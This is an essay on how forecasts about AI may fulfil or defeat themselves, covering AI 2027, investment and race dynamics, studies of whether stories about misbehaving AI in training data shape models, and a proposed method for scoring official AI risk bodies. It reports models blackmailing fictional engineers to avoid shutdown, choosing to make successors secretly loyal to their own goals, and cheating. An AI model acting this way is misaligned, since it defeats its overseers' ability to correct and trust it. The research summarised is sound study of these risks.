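Forecasts of rapid progress may attract the money that makes them come true. A company that expects human-level AI in two years has a reason to order chips now, and the extra chips speed up research. This resembles the chip industry's roadmaps, except that rival AI companies have no shared schedule.

There is little direct evidence for this. In late 2025, *AI in 2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reported that people in the industry had pushed their dates for human-level AI into the 2030s, and warned that current spending on data centres might therefore prove outdated. This shows that an investor linked the forecasts to the spending, but not how much of the spending depended on them. Sequoia Capital expected businesses to keep adopting AI regardless, and the later revenue figures support that expectation, presumably because customers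 pay for what AI already does.

A company's valuation depends on what investors expect, while its revenue depends more on present customers. If AI 2027 had greatly excited investors, valuations might have exceeded the scenario's predictions. In 2025 they fell behind those predictions, although revenue was slightly ahead. This does not support the idea that the scenario drove investment, but too many other things affect valuations for it to settle the matter.

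Forecasts of a race to superintelligence could help cause one, as in Merton's example of an arms race between two states that both expect war. So far, the evidence is mostly against this. AI 2027 described a Chinese national effort in mid-2026, but none had emerged by that August, despite more than a year of publicity for the scenario. Still, nobody knows how much the scenario affected American thinking about China, or what either government is doing in secret.

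Warnings can also lead to restrictions. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and also called for a pause. It also describes many people revising their dates in response to the same report. This is good evidence that a new assessment changed what people in the field were discussing, though they were responding to METR's measurements as well as to forecasts. It isn't evidence that policy changed.

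On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits cite company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity. If the nonprofits won, those warnings would have helped to prevent the harm they described. But the lawsuit may also lead executives to keep such estimates to themselves, which would make their public forecasts less consistent, in Murphy's sense, with what they believe.

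### Stories about bad AI as training data

Unlike forecasts about wheat or elections, forecasts about AI can affect their subject by becoming part of its training data. Companies first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet (pretraining), and then train it to behave as a useful assistant (post-training). In 2025, the AI researcher Alex Turner suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI might learn to act like the AI in them.

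Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most material about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of writing.

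The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the bad one. They took one situation from AI 2027, in which an AI system designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The last column below covers situations for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

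| Training text | Bad choices, situations with matching documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories about bad behaviour made the model worse by only six points, and only in situations like those in the stories. Good examples had a much larger effect. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed general discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, so this doesn't show that warnings were the cause.

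After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained with extra stories about bad AI now also did better than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But when they added the stories late in pretraining instead of throughout, the harm persisted after post-training.

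These were small models answering two-option questions, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 follow-up with a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, one on 230,000 of the bad ones and one on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, but gave them no safety training.

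On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents about AI behaviour mostly behaved alike, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores were indistinguishable. Either kind of document may simply have made AI behaviour more prominent to the model. OpenAI used only one kind of document and thought it might have used too little training text.

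Anthropic attaches more importance to such text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now thinks the main cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. This can fit with OpenAI's results, since a model might learn about blackmail from fiction during pretraining, while later training determines whether it acts on it.

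The blackmail test also shows how publishing a result can make the behaviour it describes either less or more likely. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers". If governments respond to the results by requiring better safeguards, such behaviour becomes less likely. But news stories about the results add to the text about AI blackmailing people, and later models may be trained on that text.

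### Which questions a forecast can move

A scorer could sort AI forecasts by how easily people who read them can affect the outcome.

| Question | Can a published forecast move it? | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| How will models score on a fixed test in six months? | Hardly, because the training is largely under way | None, or slightly self-fulfilling |
| When will a company release its next model? | Yes, if the company makes the forecast | Self-fulfilling |
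| What will an AI company be worth? | Yes, because the price depends on expectations | Self-fulfilling |
| Will two governments race to build superintelligence? | Yes, if officials believe the forecast | Self-fulfilling, unless it leads them to negotiate |
| Will people lose control of an advanced AI system? | Possibly | Self-defeating if it improves safety, self-fulfilling if it speeds up a race |

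An ordinary Brier score and a trend baseline are enough for the first question. For the others, the forecaster should state what they assume about people's reactions. The AI 2027 forecasters found that they had been unclear about this. Until August 2026, their published explanations implied that their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, although some of them had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible.

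### Does AI 2027 speed up what it describes?

The argument that such scenarios are harmful is that they could intensify the race to build superintelligence and influence AI models through their training data. A vivid story in which the leading company gains enormous power may frighten some readers, but executives and generals also learn from it what they could win. Once a reader believes that someone will build superintelligence soon, building it first can seem the safer choice.

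AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* mostly answers the charge about training data. It argues that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on fake documents about Claude cheating became more likely to cheat, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. It also calls anything the project writes "a drop in the ocean", which seems right. A 50,000-word scenario would be roughly one part in seven million of the text used to train Tice and colleagues' models, while the six-point effect took about one part in a hundred. Even counting thousands of articles about the scenario, its share would be small.

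If such text did turn out to matter, they argue, AI companies could filter it out or add good examples, which would be easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the danger. Later experiments support adding good examples for small models, but less so for OpenAI's larger one. Turner agrees that pessimists should not censor themselves. One reader of the reply objected that a model in a situation unlike anything in its post-training might fall back on characters from its pretraining data. None of these experiments rules that out for much more capable systems.

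AI 2027 may slow AI development because it has made a distant-sounding danger concrete and its authors now use their reputation to argue for a pause. Their good record so far makes that argument more persuasive. But no company or government has said that it slowed down because of the scenario, and the poor result on public attention suggests that the scenario has limited influence beyond people who already follow AI.

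Both sides may be partly right, because AI 2027 contains more than one forecast. Its forecast of fast progress could be self-fulfilling if it draws in money and talent, while its forecast of disaster could be self-defeating if it leads to better safeguards. An overall verdict on the scenario's effect would obscure this difference.

The authors' latest forecast, that AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027, will be a clearer test than the original scenario. If companies continue at full speed and AI doesn't reach that level, the forecast will count against the authors. If companies agree to a long pause early in the year, the forecast's condition of full-speed development will not have been met, so it should count as neither a hit nor a miss.

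## Scoring an AI risk foresight body, step by step

AI 2027 gave dates and numbers, so anyone could grade its forecasts within a year. The official bodies that assess AI risk write directly for governments but publish much less that a scorer could grade.

### What the official bodies publish

The longest-running official assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit Britain hosted in 2023. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads it, and more than 100 specialists contribute. Britain's science department (DSIT) published the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

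The latest edition gives a date for its broadest claim but no probabilities. Between now and 2030, progress in AI could slow or plateau, continue as before or speed up, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *International AI safety report 2026*. Those paths cover almost every possible future, so no outcome could count against the claim without a probability for each path. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) says the report considers the overall trajectory "deeply uncertain". The edition also contains specific scenarios and forecasts, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, and these would be the best place for a scorer to start. There is no known public audit of the January 2025 edition, although its short-term claims are now old enough to check.

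The United Nations appointed its own scientific panel on AI in February 2026. As Minkara explains, its 40 members serve for three years and report annually. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, describes what the panel expects in the short, medium and long term but does not define these periods. In the long term, for instance, the panel expects AI agents that organise and improve themselves. Its gravest warning, that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", has no date or probability attached.

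Some of the panel's claims would need only small changes to be scorable. It cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel expects that, if this continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The condition is clear, and the panel could have replaced "soon" with a date. If AI could already do an eight-hour task, for example, a forty-hour one would be 2.3 doublings away, or about 9 to 16 months.

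The panel's most precise economic forecast comes from an outside survey. The median forecast for US productivity growth is 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. In the main text, these figures are AI's contribution to the growth of total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, but in a footnote they are its growth from all causes. A scorer in 2030 would have to find out which one the economists meant. If productivity grew by 1.2% and AI caused only a quarter of that, the forecast would be correct under the footnote's definition, but under the main text's it would be four times the actual figure.

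The *Preliminary Report* is the first from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so there is no earlier edition to check. According to the report's web page, the next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. That would be a good occasion to grade the first one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, mainly measures the present. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests, and the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as a picture of what the most advanced systems "can and cannot currently do". Such results don't need probabilities or target dates, and another laboratory can check them by repeating the tests under the same conditions. The report was the institute's first public overview, so it has no earlier edition.

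The AI Security Institute could easily turn some of its findings into forecasts. In October 2026, it reported on protein AI models that anyone can download. Developers can make these models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data, but the institute found that further training might undo the protection. A checkable forecast would give the probability that someone will undo a named model's protection this way within a year.

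In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. In "AI Disappoints", AI has improved only a little. In another, very capable systems have spread through the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to test fully. The scenarios have a date and detailed assumptions but no probabilities, because the office wrote them to help officials test policies. Nobody can grade them fully before 2030, but a scorer could already compare them with current trends. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on a test of PhD-level science rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, so "AI Disappoints" no longer looks plausible, at least on capability.

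### A public body that grades itself

The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster, must by law publish an assessment of its own forecasts every year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compared projections from 2020, 2023 and 2024 with outcomes in the financial year 2024–25.

The OBR assumes in its forecasts that the government will keep to its stated policies, so it has to separate the effect of later decisions from its own errors. In March 2023 it underestimated public spending in 2024–25 by £101 billion. It attributes £40 billion of the gap to the economy, mainly higher inflation and interest rates, and £32 billion to later policy changes. It calls the remaining £29 billion a forecasting difference.

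The OBR calculates the policy share from the original estimate of what each measure would cost. If a measure turns out to cost more, the extra counts as a forecasting difference, so the OBR can't attribute more of a miss to policy after it knows the result.

The OBR also publishes comparisons in which it does badly. In early 2023 it expected growth of 1.8% and inflation of 0.9% in 2024, while the median outside forecasts were 1.0% and 2.4%. The actual figures were 1.1% and 2.5%. It also acknowledges when it was right by luck. Its July 2020 scenario was about right on borrowing in 2024–25, but only because it had underestimated spending by £216 billion and revenue by £180 billion, and these errors largely offset each other.

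That scenario also shows a weakness in the system. The OBR graded it in place of the official forecast from March 2020, which came out shortly before the first lockdown. The OBR explained the change and put figures for the official forecast in a supplement. Even so, a forecaster who can choose which forecast to grade can often find a flattering one.

One year's results are a poor guide to bias, so the longer record matters more. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) reviewed 27 forecasts over 13 years in *The OBR's forecast performance*. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) repeats that review's finding that the OBR tended to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said that the OBR was about as accurate as outside forecasters and typically better than the Treasury had been. Conservative Way Forward, a campaign group, complained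 that the annual reports cover only the OBR's most recent performance. That is a fair criticism of any single report, though the 2026 one includes a five-year comparison.

AI risk bodies could copy the OBR's legal duty, its fixed policy estimates and its comparison with outsiders. Much of the rest depends on advantages they don't have. The OBR forecasts the same quantities twice a year, and statisticians later publish the results, whereas an AI body may warn about an attack that has never happened. The OBR can also divide a £101 billion forecast error into parts, but when an attack doesn't happen, nobody can work out how much of that was due to policy.

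Frequent, measurable errors also help the OBR improve. After energy prices jumped in 2022, it found that the knock-on effect on other prices was about 50% of the direct effect, not the 25% it had assumed. It changed its models as a result. An AI body would learn much less about its assumptions from five years without an attack.

### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal, and no official AI body scores itself this way. It produces several entries because a single score would hide too much.

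1. Before publication, register each claim with its deadline, probability, conditions and baseline, the person who will judge it, and the reaction the body expects.
2. Sort the claims by how far publication could move the outcome.
3. Score the claims that publication can hardly move, and compare them with the baseline.
4. Score each conditional claim only on the branch that occurred.
5. Where people may have averted a harm, check for precursors that the body named in advance.
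6. Ask outsiders to list important events that the body missed.
7. Describe the body's influence separately, in words.

Suppose an AI Risk Office registers six claims and a scorer assesses them five years later. The office, its numbers and the outcomes are invented.

| Claim | Office's probability | Baseline | Could publication move it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model scores at least 80% on a fixed hacking test within a year | 75% | 60% | Hardly | It did |
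| Data centres use over 10% of the country's electricity within three years | 30% | 45% | Hardly | They did not |
| Most large hospitals use AI to help read scans within three years | 80% | 55% | Hardly | They did not |
| Outsiders break the safeguards of the next leading model within a week of its release | 40% if the law requires outside testing first, 80% if not | 60% | Yes, through the law | No law, and they broke them |
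| A serious AI-enabled attack hits the power grid within five years | 60% under the old security, 10% if the government makes the listed repairs | 5% | Yes, through the repairs | Repairs, no attack |
| Most leading AI firms stop testing for dangerous abilities within two years | 25% | 10% | Yes, directly | They did not |

The register should also specify the data that will be used to judge each claim and the date of the version to use, because later revisions can change how accurate a forecast looks. The OBR's March 2024 forecast of tax and other revenue was about right in cash but 2.1 percentage points too high as a share of GDP, largely because statisticians had since revised GDP upwards. For the electricity claim, the office could specify the first official estimate and ignore later revisions.

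Some entries might help attackers, such as a list of weaknesses in the grid. The office could file those entries with an auditor and publish them after the repairs.

### Sorting and scoring the simpler claims

The office puts a claim in the "hardly" group if it thinks publication could change the claim's probability by at most five percentage points. An error of that size adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. An outsider should approve the sorting before publication, because the office could otherwise protect its score by putting its riskiest claims in a group that doesn't count towards the average.

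| Claim | Office's loss | Baseline's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Electricity | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 | (0.45 − 0)² = 0.2025 |
| Hospitals | (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 | (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 |
| **Average** | **0.264** | **0.222** |

The office beat the baseline on two claims out of three but did worse on average, because its confident forecast about the hospitals was wrong. If most hospitals had adopted AI, its average loss would have been 0.064, against 0.188 for the baseline. With so few claims, a single outcome can reverse the ranking. A government should wait for dozens of results before judging the office's accuracy.

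### Scoring the branch that occurred

Parliament did not require outside testing, so the scorer voids the 40% forecast and uses the office's 80% forecast that the safeguards would be broken. They were broken, so the loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the baseline.

For the power grid, the scorer uses the office's 10% forecast because the government made the repairs. No attack came, so the office's loss is 0.1² = 0.01 and the baseline's is 0.05² = 0.0025. The baseline scores slightly better, as the lower forecast always does when there is no attack. If an attack had come despite the repairs, the office's loss would have been 0.81 and the baseline's 0.9025.

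These results should stay out of the main average. The office's forecasts may have influenced which branch the government chose, and therefore which numbers the scorer could use. Also, neither grid result tests the 60% forecast, which was the important warning.

The claim about firms that stop testing needs different treatment because publishing it could directly change the outcome. Its loss is 0.25² = 0.0625, against 0.01 for the baseline, but the scorer should publish these figures without drawing a conclusion from them. The loss is less informative than the office's record that it expected its own forecast to raise the chance from 10% to 25%. That record might well lead a minister to ask why the office published the forecast.

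### Precursors of the attack that didn't come

The repairs took two years. Before publishing its warning, the office named a precursor to watch for during that time, a break-in to the control systems of at least one grid company that had not yet made the repairs. The office put the chance of such a break-in at 80% if the risk under the old security really was 60%. It also asked a sceptic, who thought the risk was only 10% under the old security and 5% after repairs, and who put the chance of a break-in at 20%.

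Investigators then found a break-in, which was 80/20 = 4 times as likely on the office's view as on the sceptic's. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the office's view a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 80%.

The years without an attack after the repairs barely change this. The chance of no attack in that period was 90% on the office's view and 95% on the sceptic's, so the odds in favour of the office's view fall from 4 to 4 × 0.90/0.95 = 3.8, and its probability falls from 80% to 79%. If investigators had found no break-in, the same calculation would have given the office's view a probability of 19%.

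The result is only as reliable as the two estimates, which are judgements. The two sides also have to disagree about how likely the precursor is. If the office had named fraudulent emails sent to grid companies, both sides would have been nearly certain that some would appear, so finding them would not have favoured either.

To get evidence beyond real attacks, the government could record both sides' predictions and then have hired testers try to break into ten unrepaired sites. The tests would measure how weak the old security was, but they wouldn't show whether anyone intended to attack.

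### Missed events and influence

To find missed events, the government asks a panel that has not seen the register to list the five most serious AI-related events of the period. Suppose the list includes the break-in and the broken safeguards, both of which the office had registered. The other three are the theft of an unreleased model, a wave of fraud using cloned voices, and an AI software failure that shut down a port for a week. The office had registered none of these, so it missed three of the five events.

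The scorer should then check whether anyone else had predicted the events the office missed. If a rival body had registered the fraud, the office can't say it was unforeseeable. The register also needs a limit, perhaps 50 claims, to stop the office from listing everything.

The entry on influence is a short account with dates. It might record that ministers approved the repairs four months after the warning and cited the warning in the budget, but that an earlier review had already recommended some of the same work.

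### Objections

A body could fill its register with easy questions. If it gave 20 unlikely events a 1% chance each and none happened, its average loss would be 0.0001, which is nearly perfect, but a baseline of 1% would do just as well. To beat the baseline easily, the body could choose questions on which the baseline is obviously poor, for example because a company has already announced a change that breaks the trend. Someone else, such as a parliamentary committee, should therefore choose at least half of the questions. The OBR has less room to pick easy subjects because it has to produce the government's official forecasts of the economy and public finances.

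A body may also cite its influence to excuse a missed forecast, but under this procedure it can do so only if it registered the reaction and the expected size of its effect. If the office had written only "60% within five years", it would take a loss of 0.6² = 0.36 even if its warning had saved the grid. That is harsh, but it gives the office a reason to state its conditions next time. The OBR's use of original cost estimates follows the same principle.

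Scoring might make bodies soften their warnings. Most simply, a body could write that an attack "could" happen and give no probability. To discourage this, the panel should count an event as missed if the register mentioned it without a probability. A body could also report lower probabilities than it believes. That would worsen its expected score if no one acted on the forecast, but officials may worry less about the average than about public embarrassment. If no attack came, a forecast of 60% would lose 0.36 and one of 30% only 0.09.

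Governments can reduce this fear by keeping budgets and jobs independent of the scores and by publishing results in batches. Some fear would probably remain, because an official who raises a false alarm may still face hostile questions in parliament, whatever the scoring rule.

A large panel would also struggle to agree on a probability for a catastrophe. The United Nations report represents a broad consensus among the panel's forty members, who come from different countries and don't have to endorse every point. Any probability they all accepted might be very cautious. Each member could instead give a probability in private, and the panel could publish the median and the spread. The scorer would grade the median, and the spread would show governments how much the experts disagree.

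Catastrophes are too rare to test a body's calibration. Suppose a body gives each of 20 independent catastrophes a 1% chance, and a critic gives each a 0.1% chance. The probability that none happens is 0.99²⁰ = 82% if the body is right and 0.999²⁰ = 98% if the critic is right. If none happens, the evidence therefore favours the critic by a factor of only 1.2. It would take about 330 such forecasts with no catastrophe to favour the critic by a factor of 20.

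On present evidence, good scores on everyday claims can't show that a body's estimates of catastrophe are reliable. In the existential-risk tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophe. Waiting for better evidence is also risky because, as the UN panel points out, it may arrive too late to act on.

A scorer can still check whether the precursors appeared and whether the body's probabilities for different horizons are consistent. Those checks can expose a careless warning, but they can't show whether the true risk is 1% or 0.1%. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe has to allow for both possibilities.
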